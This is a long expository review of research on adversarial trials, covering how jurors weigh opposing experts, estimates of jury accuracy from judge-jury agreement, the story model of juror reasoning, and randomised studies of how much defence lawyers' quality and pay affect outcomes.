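Researchers can easily test whether the Supreme Court's confidence in opposing experts is justified by putting a flaw in an expert's evidence and seeing whether jurors notice it. Levett and Kovera (2008) gave mock jurors a written trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some jurors also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version explained what was wrong with the defence expert's methods.

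The second expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony but no better at telling sound research from flawed. Jurors who heard the second expert returned more guilty verdicts, regardless of whether the defence expert's research was sound and whether the second expert addressed its methods. Scepticism of all experts therefore hurts the party whose case depends more on expert evidence.

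Margaret Kovera's lab, in *Expert Evidence*, attributes the scepticism to two beliefs. One is that experts are "hired guns", which Murrie and colleagues' results partly justify. The other is that disagreement between experts shows that their field lacks consensus. The second belief is a mistake in an adversarial trial, because each side looks for a supporting expert however lopsided opinion in the field is. A jury that hears one expert from each side may be unable to tell a field split 95 to 5 from one split evenly.

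General scepticism, which makes jurors doubt sound and flawed evidence equally, reduces errors only when most of the evidence is flawed. Suppose that 80 of 100 studies presented in court are sound, and that jurors accept 70 per cent of each kind. They wrongly reject 24 sound studies and wrongly accept 14 flawed ones, making 38 errors. If opposing experts lower the acceptance rate to 40 per cent for both kinds, the errors rise to 56. If only half of the studies are sound, jurors make 50 errors at either acceptance rate.

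Some ways of explaining a flaw do help jurors. Kovera reports that jurors were better at judging a study when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show them its flaws and how these undermined the other expert's conclusions. A scientifically informed cross-examination helped them recognise that a study lacked a control group, but not that a test gave inconsistent results or failed to measure what it was supposed to measure. Perhaps a missing control group is easier to point out.

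Even jurors who notice a weakness in an expert's evidence may not act on it. In a study by McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez, mock jurors gave lower ratings to research without a control group, but their verdicts did not change. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* describes a similar result for cases in which a child had withdrawn an accusation. Participants rated research-based testimony as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect the difference.

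### Technical language and impressive credentials

Cooper and colleagues tested whether jurors rely on an expert's credentials when they cannot follow his testimony. They showed 54 mock jurors an hour-long video of a trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a worker's cancer. A biochemist testified for the worker and an epidemiologist for the company. The biochemist gave the same evidence either in plain words, such as "liver disease", or in technical ones, such as "hepatomegaly". In some versions he had studied and taught at prestigious universities and published widely, and in others he had a more modest career. The company's expert always used technical language and had distinguished credentials.

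| Biochemist's language and credentials | Found for the worker | Average estimate that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, impressive | 91% | 96% |
| Technical, modest | 64% | 49% |
| Plain, impressive | 64% | 53% |
| Plain, modest | 83% | 70% |

Impressive credentials made the biochemist more persuasive to jurors when the language was technical, but not when it was plain. Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors relied on content when they could understand it and on credentials when they could not.

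The verdicts alone are weak evidence that the effect of an expert's credentials depends on the language of the testimony. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for the difference between 91 and 64 per cent. But the groups had only 12 and 16 members, and the test they name gives a p-value of about 0.18 for 11 out of 12 compared with 10 out of 16. The estimates about PCBs are more convincing, because the effect of credentials on them clearly did depend on the language.

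A confused juror could reasonably give some weight to credentials if better qualified experts are more often right. The jurors did not simply follow the better qualified expert, though. In the top row of the table, both experts were about equally distinguished, and the worker won 91 per cent of the votes. The experiment had no correct verdict, so it can show what moved the jurors but not whether they became less accurate.

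In Cooper and colleagues' trial, a distinguished biochemist was much more persuasive in technical language than in plain words, which gives lawyers a reason not to ask such an expert to speak more simply. *Individual versus group decision making* cites other research in which complex language made mock jurors less likely to recognise flaws in the science and more attentive to an expert's pay and how often he testified. An opposing advocate could correct this by explaining the jargon, but Cooper and colleagues' trial did not test that, because the company's expert was as hard to follow as the biochemist and there was no cross-examination.

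### Competing experts on problems with known answers

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, measured accuracy directly by replacing the trial with mathematics problems. University students had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each problem. They gained 50 cents if they were right, lost 50 cents if they were wrong, and could leave the problem blank. Before each problem, the researchers picked two other students as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert gained 50 cents for each listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered wrongly. The other expert's payments were reversed. Each expert recommended one of the answers to the listeners and was free to lie. The listeners knew that the experts had opposite interests, but not which one gained when they answered correctly.

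The researchers then changed the rules. In some rounds, they fined experts for lying. In others, they replaced any lie with the truth before the listeners heard it. In another variation, the experts gave reasons and replied to each other in up to three turns each, and the listeners read a transcript. The experts could choose correct or incorrect reasons from a list or write their own.

The table shows estimated earnings per problem in cents. "Weaker" and "stronger" listeners scored below and above the group's median on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test. A problem counted as hard if fewer than half of the students who worked alone solved it.

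| | Weaker listeners | Stronger listeners | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Competing experts only | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| With reasons and replies | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| With a $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| With a $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| With every statement checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| With half of the statements checked | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |

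These figures come from a statistical model, which is why one of them exceeds the possible maximum of 50 cents.

Competition alone did not help weaker listeners and helped stronger ones only a little. But it did help on hard problems, where earnings rose from 2 to 13 cents. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, an earlier analysis of the same experiments with 324 people, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) trace the benefit of competition to occasions when both experts gave the true answer. Listeners were then 37 percentage points more likely to be right.

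Boudreau and McCubbins call trusting two identical statements a rule of thumb, but it was also sound reasoning. One expert always gained from telling the truth, so when the experts agreed, both were probably telling the truth. They agreed on a false answer only twice. So the listeners benefited mainly when the expert who was paid for wrong answers told the truth anyway. If that expert had contradicted the truthful one every time, the listeners would have learned nothing from the statements alone.

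When the experts exchanged reasons, with one always telling the truth and the other always lying, weaker listeners earned 27 cents per problem, compared with 7 cents when they heard only answers. The arguments themselves must have helped them work out who was right. Weaker listeners earned about as much when the researchers guaranteed that both statements were true, although people seem to have made careless mistakes in that condition too.

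When the experts exchanged reasons, both weaker and stronger listeners improved, but the estimated gap between them was 7 cents, the same as without experts. Boudreau and McCubbins describe the gap as closed, but only in the sense that it was no longer statistically significant, and there was less data, which made the estimate more uncertain. Even the "weaker" students were good at mathematics by national standards, with some scoring as high as the 87th percentile, so the experiment gives little idea of how someone with no aptitude for the subject would do.

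On hard problems, hearing the experts' reasons and replies did not help listeners, who earned 12 cents with them and 13 cents without. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the arguments were too difficult, or that the experts just accused each other of lying. The exchange made people more accurate when they could follow it, but apparently confused them otherwise. This is discouraging for people who most need advocates' help on hard questions.

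Fines worked much better on hard problems, and small fines worked almost as well as large ones. A $1 fine made the experts 41 percentage points more likely to tell the truth, compared with 44 for a $15 fine. This is surprising because an expert can still gain by lying after paying $1. Suppose there are 11 listeners. If the expert who gains from wrong answers tells the truth, the experts agree, everyone answers correctly and he loses $5.50. If he lies and the listeners guess, about half are wrong and he roughly breaks even, so lying leaves him about $4.50 better off even after the fine. Small fines may have worked partly because a lie fools hardly anyone on easy problems, so it isn't worth even a small fine. The students may also have disliked being caught lying, which would matter less to a professional advocate.

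The fines also depended on the researchers knowing the answer. A court that already knew which expert was wrong would not need their testimony, but a fine could still work if the truth were likely to come out later. Fines would not help with experts like those in Murrie's study, who apparently believed what they reported.

When half of the statements were checked, listeners lost 9 cents on average on hard problems, worse than if they had heard no experts. This result is harder to explain, because listeners would often have heard the truth from both experts and should have done better. Each version of the experiment used a different selection of problems, so a few unusual problems may account for an odd result. Adding a conditional fine of $1 to the same checks raised earnings on hard problems to 43 cents, but a fine of $2 raised them to only 14 cents. The general benefit of fines and checks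 is therefore more reliable than any single figure in the table.

### Remedies

A court can appoint its own expert, as the German judges did in Murray's exercise. The parties then don't choose the expert, and the expert has no side to favour. Suppose 70 per cent of the experts in a field would give the correct answer. A court that appoints one at random and accepts that expert's answer is right 70 per cent of the time, and a court that appoints three at random and follows the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. If each party chose an expert to support its side, the two would contradict each other whatever the rest of the field thought, and a jury that could not follow their arguments would have to guess.

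The disadvantages are that the result then depends on one person's work and that, as in Kim's model, the cost may deter the judge from consulting an expert. *Optimal Resort to Court-Appointed Experts*, another economic model, finds that the judge and the expert may each put in less effort because the other is also working on the question, and that judges may appoint experts too often. These models analyze incentives and don't measure accuracy. An unopposed expert can also do great damage. *The Role of the Court*, from a Canadian public inquiry, describes how the pathologist Charles Smith often gave evidence on children's deaths with little or no challenge, in cases that led to the inquiry.

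Some courts in Australia and Canada let each side keep its own expert but change how the experts testify. As Kovera's lab describes it, the experts meet without the lawyers before the trial and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. The judge tells the jury what they agree on. The experts then testify together about their disagreements, question each other, and take questions from the judge and the lawyers. Practitioners call this concurrent evidence, or "hot tubbing".

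Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments give some indirect support for each part of this procedure. The joint report asks opposing experts to state what they agree on. In the experiments, when speakers faced no fines and gave no reasons, agreement between opponents was the most useful thing listeners heard. Agreement between experts may be less reliable if they share an assumption or compromise to finish the report. The experts also question each other, which resembles the exchange of reasons in the experiments, so it might help jurors with easier disputes but do little for harder ones. The lawyers still choose the experts. Kovera's lab designed experiments to test the procedure's effects on partisan drift, jurors' decisions and lawyers' hiring strategies.

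Teaching jurors to evaluate research would address the problem more directly. Kovera doubts that a trial leaves enough time for this, since psychology students take semester-long courses to learn the same skills. In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett (2005) tested several ways of making opposing experts more useful to jurors, and thought these methods had potential but needed more testing. The visual demonstration that Kovera describes has better support, perhaps because it taught jurors about one flaw instead of research methods in general. Asking experts to use plain language is another modest change, and in Cooper and colleagues' experiment, plain language removed the advantage of an impressive career.

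In *Expertise on Trial*, Dillon (2018) argues that most reform proposals can only reduce the problem, because they expect judges and jurors to become competent in every science that comes before them. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, point out that judges have difficulty evaluating scientific evidence both when they decide whether to admit it and when they decide cases themselves, so replacing the jury with a judge would not remove the difficulty.

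## How accurate juries are

Most jury trials depend more on witnesses and documents than on science. Researchers have tried to estimate how often juries decide these trials correctly, mainly by comparing the jury's verdict with the one the presiding judge would have reached. Because judge and jury heard the same lawyers, this comparison tests the fact-finder, not adversarial procedure as a whole. If neither side's lawyer found a witness who could have cleared the defendant, judge and jury both decide without her testimony and will probably agree.

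### What judges thought of the same cases

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials of the 1950s, the largest set of such second opinions. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), an American research organisation, gathered similar data in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC, in 2000 and 2001, asking judges for their own verdict before the jury returned. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) compared the two sets. The table leaves out trials in which the jury could not agree on a verdict.

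| | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both acquit | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Total agreement | 80% | 77% |

Much of this agreement would occur by chance, because judges and juries both convict most defendants. In the NCSC cases, judges would have convicted 81.7 per cent and juries convicted 69.6 per cent. If both had reached their verdicts at random and independently at those rates, they would have agreed 62 per cent of the time.

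Agreement also varied widely by location. Judge and jury agreed in 88 per cent of the Los Angeles cases and 89 per cent of the Phoenix cases, but in only 66 per cent in the Bronx and 64 per cent in Washington. Eisenberg and colleagues warn against concluding that Bronx juries are worse. If Bronx juries have a reputation for acquitting, prosecutors and defence lawyers will take that into account when deciding which cases to settle by plea, so a different mix of cases will go to trial.

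In England, Zander surveyed over 800 trials in two weeks of 1992 and revisited the results in 2026 in *What the Crown Court Study tells as to Whether Trial by Jury*. Judges found the verdict surprising in 4 per cent of convictions and 25 per cent of acquittals. They thought that 29 per cent of jury acquittals were inexplicable or went against the weight of the evidence or the judge's directions, while defence barristers thought so of 16 per cent. Zander takes the answers as strong support for juries, since most people in every group found the verdict understandable. But a judge can understand a verdict and still think it wrong, so a judge's lack of surprise is less informative than the verdict the judge would have given.

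### From agreement to accuracy

Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, shows how to turn an agreement rate into an estimate of accuracy. Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability p, and that an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. They agree when both are right, with probability p², and when both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate r is therefore

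r = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving this equation for p gives

p = ½(1 ± √(2r − 1)).

With r = 0.77, the plus sign gives an accuracy of about 0.87 and the minus sign about 0.13. Both answers fit the agreement rate, because a judge and jury who were nearly always wrong would agree as often as a pair who were nearly always right. Spencer takes the higher answer, which means juries erred in about one case in eight. The same calculation gives 0.89 for the 1950s trials.

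The figure of 0.87 is probably too high, because judge and jury do not err independently. Suppose that in 10 of every 100 trials a convincing liar fools them both, and that in the other 90 they err independently. An agreement rate of 77 per cent then means that each is right in only about 76 of the 100. A shared prejudice, such as distrust of defendants from a certain neighbourhood, will also make them agree more often while making both less accurate.

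Some cases are also harder than others for everybody. In part of their study, Kalven and Zeisel asked judges whether the evidence had been clear or the question close. Judge and jury agreed in 614 of 675 clear cases but only 307 of 516 close ones. The formula gives an accuracy of 87 per cent when applied to all 1,191 cases together. When applied separately, it gives 95 per cent for the clear cases and 72 per cent for the close ones, an average of 85 per cent across all the cases. Sorting the cases into two groups thus lowers the estimate by two percentage points, and finer sorting might lower it further. The 72 per cent figure is the more relevant one for how lay judges do when the answer is in real doubt.

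The estimate assumes that judges and juries are equally accurate. It falls to 82 per cent for juries if judges are right 10 percentage points more often, and rises to 92 per cent if juries are right 10 points more often. Spencer thinks judges are probably at least as accurate as juries on average, since they have more experience and sometimes see evidence that the jury does not.

### Convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty

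An overall error rate combines false convictions with false acquittals. To separate them, Spencer used ratings that the NCSC had collected from judges and jurors of how strongly the evidence favoured each side. The judge and jury each had two possible verdicts and three possible ratings of the evidence, which makes 36 combinations. Spencer fitted a statistical model in which every defendant belongs to one of two hidden groups, guilty or not guilty, and estimated the group sizes and error rates that best reproduce how often each combination occurred. These results, with standard errors in brackets, are from Spencer (2007), *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*.

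| | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 0.83 (0.03) | 0.88 (0.04) |
| Chance that an innocent defendant is convicted | 0.25 (0.07) | 0.37 (0.09) |
| Chance that a guilty defendant is acquitted | 0.14 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.02) |
| Share of convicted defendants who are innocent | 0.10 (0.03) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| Share of acquitted defendants who are guilty | 0.32 (0.09) | 0.07 (0.07) |

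By the model's estimate, 28 per cent of defendants are innocent. In 100 trials, juries would therefore convict about 7 innocent people and acquit about 10 guilty ones. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. On these figures, fewer than two guilty people escape for each innocent person convicted.

Judges appear slightly more accurate than juries, but the difference is no larger than its standard error. It also depends on the mix of defendants. Somebody who convicted everyone without hearing evidence would have been right 72 per cent of the time. If half of the defendants had been innocent, and the error rates for guilty and innocent defendants had stayed the same, judges and juries would have been equally accurate, each being right in about 80 per cent of cases.

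The model's hidden groups may not correspond exactly to guilt and innocence. A jury should acquit a guilty defendant if the prosecution fails to prove its case, but the model uses only verdicts and ratings, so it may classify him as innocent. Some of the "false convictions" could therefore be convictions of guilty people on thin evidence. The model also assumes that judge and jury err independently, given the defendant's true status and the evidence ratings. A persuasive liar who makes weak evidence look strong to both would violate this assumption, and the true error rates would then probably be higher.

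The sample is small and unusual. The analysis used 271 cases, so the rate for innocent defendants depends on about 76 people, and nobody knows which defendants they were. In five cases, jurors rated the evidence as weak but convicted anyway. Leaving those five out lowers the estimated chance of convicting an innocent defendant from 0.25 to 0.17. The NCSC chose Los Angeles and Washington because of concern about hung juries there, and it did not sample cases at random. Spencer warns against applying the figures to any other cases, even in the same four places. The figures are consistent with an error rate of at least one in eight in these trials, but they give only a rough idea of how many errors were wrongful convictions and how many were wrongful acquittals. Exonerations provide a separate check on the share of convicted people who are innocent.

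### Deciding by story

Jurors hear evidence out of order from witnesses who each know only a fragment, and conflicting accounts of the same moment may come days apart. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, proposed that people facing such a task first summarise the evidence as a causal explanation. They found that jurors' explanations usually take the form of a story. They recruited people who had been called for jury duty but not chosen for a trial. According to the Geophysical Institute in Alaska, the recruits watched a film of a murder trial performed by professional actors and then explained in detail how they had reached a verdict.

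In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington divide a juror's decision into three stages. The juror builds a story from the testimony, her knowledge of similar events and her sense of what a complete story needs, such as a motive for each action. She then learns the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions. Finally, she looks for the verdict that best matches her story. If her story includes a man pinned against a wall, she has to decide whether he was "unable to escape", as a plea of self-defence may require. She is more confident if her story covers the evidence, has no gaps or contradictions, fits what she knows of the world and has no good rival.

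An experiment on the order of evidence supports the model. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes how Pennington and Hastie gave people the statements from a trial, with each side's evidence arranged either in the order of that side's story or in roughly the order in which the witnesses had testified. When the prosecution's evidence was in story order and the defence's was in witness order, 78 per cent voted to convict, the highest rate for any arrangement. The rate was lowest when this was reversed. In another experiment, people remembered more of the statements that fitted the verdict they had chosen, and also falsely remembered statements that they had only inferred from the story.

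Story order has no connection with guilt, so its effect on jurors is a source of error that a skilled advocate can exploit. It should matter less when both sides tell a clear story, because the juror then has to compare two explanations of the same evidence, as the tribunal does in Froeb and colleagues' model. But she may still favour the wrong side, because a lie can have fewer gaps than an honest account. Hastie and Pennington conclude that jurors give too much weight to whether the story is coherent, and too little to the credibility of the sources and the strength of each inference.

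Stories also affect how jurors understand the law. In one of the mock trials, the judge explained that a defendant who claims self-defence must first "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Many jurors thought the defendant should never have gone where the fight began, and wrongly concluded that he had lost the right to defend himself. Many people imagine kidnapping as the abduction of a child for ransom, and jurors convict less often when the crime meets the legal definition but does not fit that picture. Hastie and Pennington tested mostly ordinary criminal cases and found a few jurors who did not reason this way.

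### Evidence, sympathy and forbidden information

Verdicts depend heavily on the strength of the evidence. In the NCSC trials, juries convicted in 17 per cent of cases when they rated the prosecution's evidence as weak, 61 per cent when they rated it as medium and 98 per cent when they rated it as strong. However, jurors gave these ratings after the verdict, and people who have just convicted someone are likely to describe the evidence as strong. The judge's rating is a better test because the jury's decision could not influence it. Juries convicted in 46 per cent of cases when the judge rated the evidence as weak, 61 per cent when the judge rated it as medium and 87 per cent when the judge rated it as strong. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complicated evidence or law explained why judges and juries disagreed.

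Juries seem to want more proof than judges do. On a scale from 1 (evidence strongly favours the defence) to 7 (evidence strongly favours the prosecution), judges would have convicted in 65 per cent of the cases they rated at 4, compared with about half for juries. At 5, judges would have convicted in over 90 per cent and juries in nearly 80. Eisenberg and colleagues also cite a survey that suggests the opposite. Asked to express "reasonable doubt" as a number, judges required an 89 per cent probability of guilt and jurors only 79. But the survey included just 25 jurors, and people's decisions are better evidence of their standard than the number they name.

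A higher standard of proof explains only some of the juries' leniency. According to Erlanger's *Jury Research in America*, Kalven and Zeisel attributed 54 per cent of disagreements between judge and jury to issues of evidence, 29 per cent to the jury's feelings about the law, 11 per cent to its feelings about the defendant and 6 per cent to other factors. Juries treated 56 per cent of sympathetic defendants more leniently than the judge would have, compared with 13 per cent of unattractive ones. Kalven and Zeisel thought that jurors rarely acquitted in open defiance of the law, and instead let their feelings settle doubts about the evidence. Kalven and Zeisel got their reasons for the disagreements from judges, who had not heard the jurors deliberate.

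Kalven and Zeisel also argued that misunderstanding the evidence could not be the main reason juries disagreed with judges, because confused juries would err in both directions and these juries nearly always erred towards leniency. This argument is reasonable for criminal trials, but Erlanger points out that in civil trials, where judges and juries agreed about as often (in 78 per cent of cases), their disagreements did not consistently favour one side. The argument therefore cannot rule out misunderstanding as the main cause of disagreement in civil trials.

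Jurors sometimes learn things they are legally required to ignore. In civil trials, for example, a defendant's insurance isn't supposed to affect how much he owes. Erlanger reports that when someone mentioned insurance and the judge told the jury to disregard it, the award often went up, because the instruction had drawn attention to it. Under the story model, such instructions may also fail because once a fact has become part of the story, jurors can't easily work out what the rest would have meant without it.

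News coverage before a trial could do similar damage. A juror who has read that the defendant confessed may have a story in mind before the first witness speaks, and the confession may never come up in court, where the defence could challenge it. Hastie and Pennington had not studied trials that arouse prejudice or strong emotion, so their experiments do not show how large this effect is. Opposed advocates offer little protection against it, because neither can respond to something a juror has read but not mentioned.

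### What deliberation can correct

A jury has a clear advantage over a single lay judge because its members can correct one another. If each of 12 jurors has a 30 per cent chance of remembering a detail, and their memories are independent, the chance that at least one remembers it is nearly 99 per cent. Erlanger cites research in which discussion improved jurors' recall and understanding of the evidence. This help matters most in long trials. In Zander's survey, 27 per cent of jurors in trials that lasted over a week had difficulty remembering the evidence, compared with 5 per cent in one-day trials.

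Discussion seldom changes the result, though. Erlanger estimates that the majority on the first ballot eventually wins in about 90 per cent of cases. Discussion after that ballot can therefore raise or lower the jury's accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. If the first majority is right in 85 per cent of cases, the final verdict must be right in between 75 and 95 per cent. Accuracy would reach either limit only if the reversals all corrected errors or all introduced them. Jurors may also have influenced each other before they first voted, so these figures do not measure the whole effect of discussion.

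Most of a jury's accuracy must therefore come from the views its members hold when they first vote. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 why counting such views can work well. If n people, with n odd, vote independently and each is right with probability q, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If q is above one-half, P rises towards certainty as the group grows. Eleven people who are each right two-thirds of the time produce a correct majority 88 per cent of the time, close to Spencer's simple estimate for juries.

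When q is below one-half, the theorem works in reverse, and adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 60 per cent of people misunderstand an instruction such as the one about avoiding combat, a majority of 11 jurors will misunderstand it about 75 per cent of the time. Discussion may only reassure them that everyone else read it the same way. Erlanger describes a study of mock juries in which the legal test of insanity was whether the defendant could tell right from wrong. Only 8 of the 12 juries examined explicitly considered that test.

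Jurors' lack of independence is an equally serious problem, because they all watch the same trial. If a liar convinces everyone in 10 per cent of cases, no jury, however large, can be right more than 90 per cent of the time. The same limit would apply to a panel of people who all judged the same AI debate. Verdicts also show that jurors are far from independent. Twelve independent jurors who each had a 90 per cent chance of voting to convict a guilty defendant would all do so only 28 per cent of the time. Yet in the NCSC study, fewer than 9 per cent of juries failed to reach a verdict. Jurors must either start with similar views or change one another's votes, and a juror who just gives in to the majority adds no information.

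### Professional judges

Judges also seem to decide by story. Hastie and Pennington showed two of their mock trials to four judges, who summarised the evidence as narratives much as jurors had. But the judges knew from the start which facts the possible verdicts required, and looked for them. They also spent much more time than jurors on the credibility of witnesses and the strength of inferences. At the end they usually compared the case with earlier ones instead of checking each legal requirement. One explained that the case was "a typical barroom brawl situation" and so could not be first-degree murder. Experience can make such comparisons reliable, but it can also lead a judge to overlook what is unusual about a case. With only four judges, the study can only suggest how judges think.

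Training does not necessarily help judges with unfamiliar subjects either. The judges in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment were as likely to admit a flawed scientific study as a sound one. A judge who hears a case alone must often look at disputed evidence before excluding it, so she has to disregard information that a jury would never have received. She also has nobody to remind her of details she forgets.

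In England, the government has proposed that judges sitting alone should hear cases with a likely sentence of three years or less. Zander expects this change to lead to fewer acquittals. In the American cases that Spencer modelled, using the judge's verdict instead of the jury's would have prevented about 8 false acquittals per 100 trials and added about 3 false convictions, although the estimate for false convictions is barely larger than its standard error.

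## What happens when one advocate is better or richer

If verdicts depended only on the facts, a defendant would get the same verdict with any lawyer. Lawyers' past results are a poor guide to whether the choice of lawyer matters, because rich clients hire lawyers with good reputations, and those lawyers can turn down weak cases.

A better lawyer can have a much worse record if they take weaker cases. Suppose lawyer A wins acquittals for 60 per cent of clients with strong cases and 10 per cent of clients with weak ones, while lawyer B wins them for 70 and 20 per cent. If A takes 80 strong cases and 20 weak ones, 50 of A's 100 clients are acquitted. If B takes 20 strong cases and 80 weak ones, 30 of B's are acquitted. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in court files, such as the charge, but not for a weakness in the evidence that only the lawyer noticed.

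Random assignment avoids this problem, even for features of a case that nobody records. Some American courts assign lawyers to poor defendants by lottery, or by a rota that works much like one. The lawyers are either salaried staff of a public defender's office or private lawyers whom the court appoints and pays.

### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

From April 1993, Philadelphia assigned every fifth poor defendant charged with murder to the public defenders, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. Anderson and Heaton studied 3,157 of these defendants, charged between 1994 and 2005, in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012). The two groups were similar in age, race and criminal record, though defendants assigned to the public defenders were slightly less likely to face a weapons charge.

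Many defendants later changed lawyers. Some found the money to hire one, and the public defenders had to give up cases in which they had a conflict of interest, for example because they had once represented a witness. By the formal arraignment, public defenders represented 59.2 per cent of the defendants originally assigned to them and 15.5 per cent of the others. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared the groups as first assigned, and then scaled up the difference:

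effect of a public defender = difference in outcomes / difference in the share with a public defender.

For life sentences, the rates were 19.5 and 26.2 per cent, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. Dividing by 0.437 gives an effect of about 15 points. The last column of the table shows similar estimates that also adjust for the charges, the defendant's record and other details.

| Outcome | Assigned to appointed private lawyers | Assigned to public defenders | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
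|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −4 points (not significant) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −11 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −16 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | +21 points |

Public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19 per cent, life sentences by 62 per cent and expected time in prison by 24 per cent, relative to the average for defendants assigned appointed lawyers. The effect on life sentences is the most convincing. It was larger, at 21 percentage points, among codefendants in the same case, where the police work and witnesses were the same. The effect on murder convictions is less certain. Without the adjustments it was only 5 percentage points and not statistically significant, and the adjusted figure is no longer significant after correcting for the number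 of outcomes tested.

Anderson and Heaton also ran an analysis that did not rely on random assignment. They adjusted for the same recorded details, but estimated the effect on life sentences at only 5 points and found no reduction in murder convictions. In this case, selection hid most of the difference between the lawyers.

Studies of other courts found smaller gaps in the same direction. Shem-Tov, in *Make or Buy?*, compared codefendants in San Francisco and found that public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22 per cent and the length of sentences by 10 per cent. Anderson and Heaton report that public defenders in federal courts obtained sentences 16 per cent shorter than appointed private lawyers did.

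### Argument or preparation

A better advocate may argue more persuasively from the same evidence or bring the court more evidence. Most of what is known about the Philadelphia lawyers points to how much work they did before trial.

An appointed lawyer in Philadelphia received a flat $2,000 to prepare a murder case for trial, however long it took. In federal murder cases where the death penalty was legally possible but prosecutors were not authorised to seek it, lawyers spent a median of 436 hours preparing. A Philadelphia lawyer who spent that long would have earned less than $5 an hour. The court paid up to $400 more for each day of trial, so a lawyer could earn more by going to trial but not by preparing longer.

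The public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs, and had investigators and a budget for experts. Appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for the money. One lawyer said judges would typically allow $500 for an expert, while a good medical expert charged at least $2,500 a day. Judges also chose which lawyers to appoint, and some lawyers believed judges favoured those who kept trials short.

Appointed lawyers usually worked alone, and one described a "defense lawyer syndrome" of overrating one's own case. Spamann's law students similarly came to believe in their assigned side. A partner who questions the theory of the case can correct this overconfidence before the client turns down a good plea offer.

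These explanations come largely from interviews with 20 judges and lawyers. Some of the appointed lawyers thought they were at least as good at trial as the public defenders, and one considered time with the client "highly overrated". Anderson had worked for a unit of the public defenders' organisation until 2004, which could have influenced how he interpreted the interviews but could not have affected the rota. But court records support the interviews. Anderson and Heaton reviewed 40 death penalty cases in which courts had ruled that an appointed Philadelphia lawyer's work was inadequate, and found a pattern of poor preparation. In one case, the lawyer never met his client before the trial and remembered only one phone call, which lasted less than half an hour.

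The public defenders may have been better in court too. Among defendants who did not plead guilty, courts convicted about 72 per cent of those assigned to appointed lawyers and 66 per cent of those assigned to public defenders. But public defenders persuaded more clients to plead guilty, and if those clients had the weakest cases, the rest would have been easier to defend.

In *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, Agan, Freedman and Owens (2021) separated skill from effort by comparing how the same lawyers did when a court assigned them and when a client hired them. In one large Texas jurisdiction, defendants with court-assigned lawyers did worse than those who hired their own. Differences between the cases explained much of the gap, and most of the rest arose because the same lawyers did worse when assigned. A lawyer has the same skill in both kinds of case, so this suggests less effort or fewer resources.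 However, defendants weren't randomly given assigned or hired lawyers, and a client with money may also have relatives who can track down witnesses.

How lawyers are paid can change how hard they work, even when the same lawyers take the cases. Andrew Lee found that lawyers on flat fees reported spending 11 per cent fewer hours on poor clients' cases and were 36 per cent more likely to finish a case on the day they first met the defendant. Guilty pleas increased, and he found no significant change in which lawyers took the work. In Philadelphia, flat fees for preparation were associated with too few guilty pleas, because the court also paid lawyers for each day of trial. Poorly paid lawyers apparently choose whichever course involves the least work for the pay, which may be a hasty plea or an unprepared trial.

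### Lawyers with the same resources

Lawyers who work under the same conditions still get different results. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, studied 76 public defenders in Las Vegas, whose office assigned them 11,866 felony cases at random. Clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than clients of a lawyer at the 10th.

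Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, studied 180 private lawyers whom a Texas county appointed by rota for minor crimes. Some of the difference between lawyers' results is luck, because some may draw easier cases, so the researchers moved each lawyer's score towards the average, and further for those with fewer cases. Courts dismissed 53 per cent of the charges overall, and having a lawyer at the 90th percentile instead of the 10th raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points. The gap was about 10 points for Black defendants and 6 for White ones. A lawyer who was unusually good at winning dismissals for Black clients was hardly better than average for White clients, so a lawyer who is good for one client may not be as good for another.

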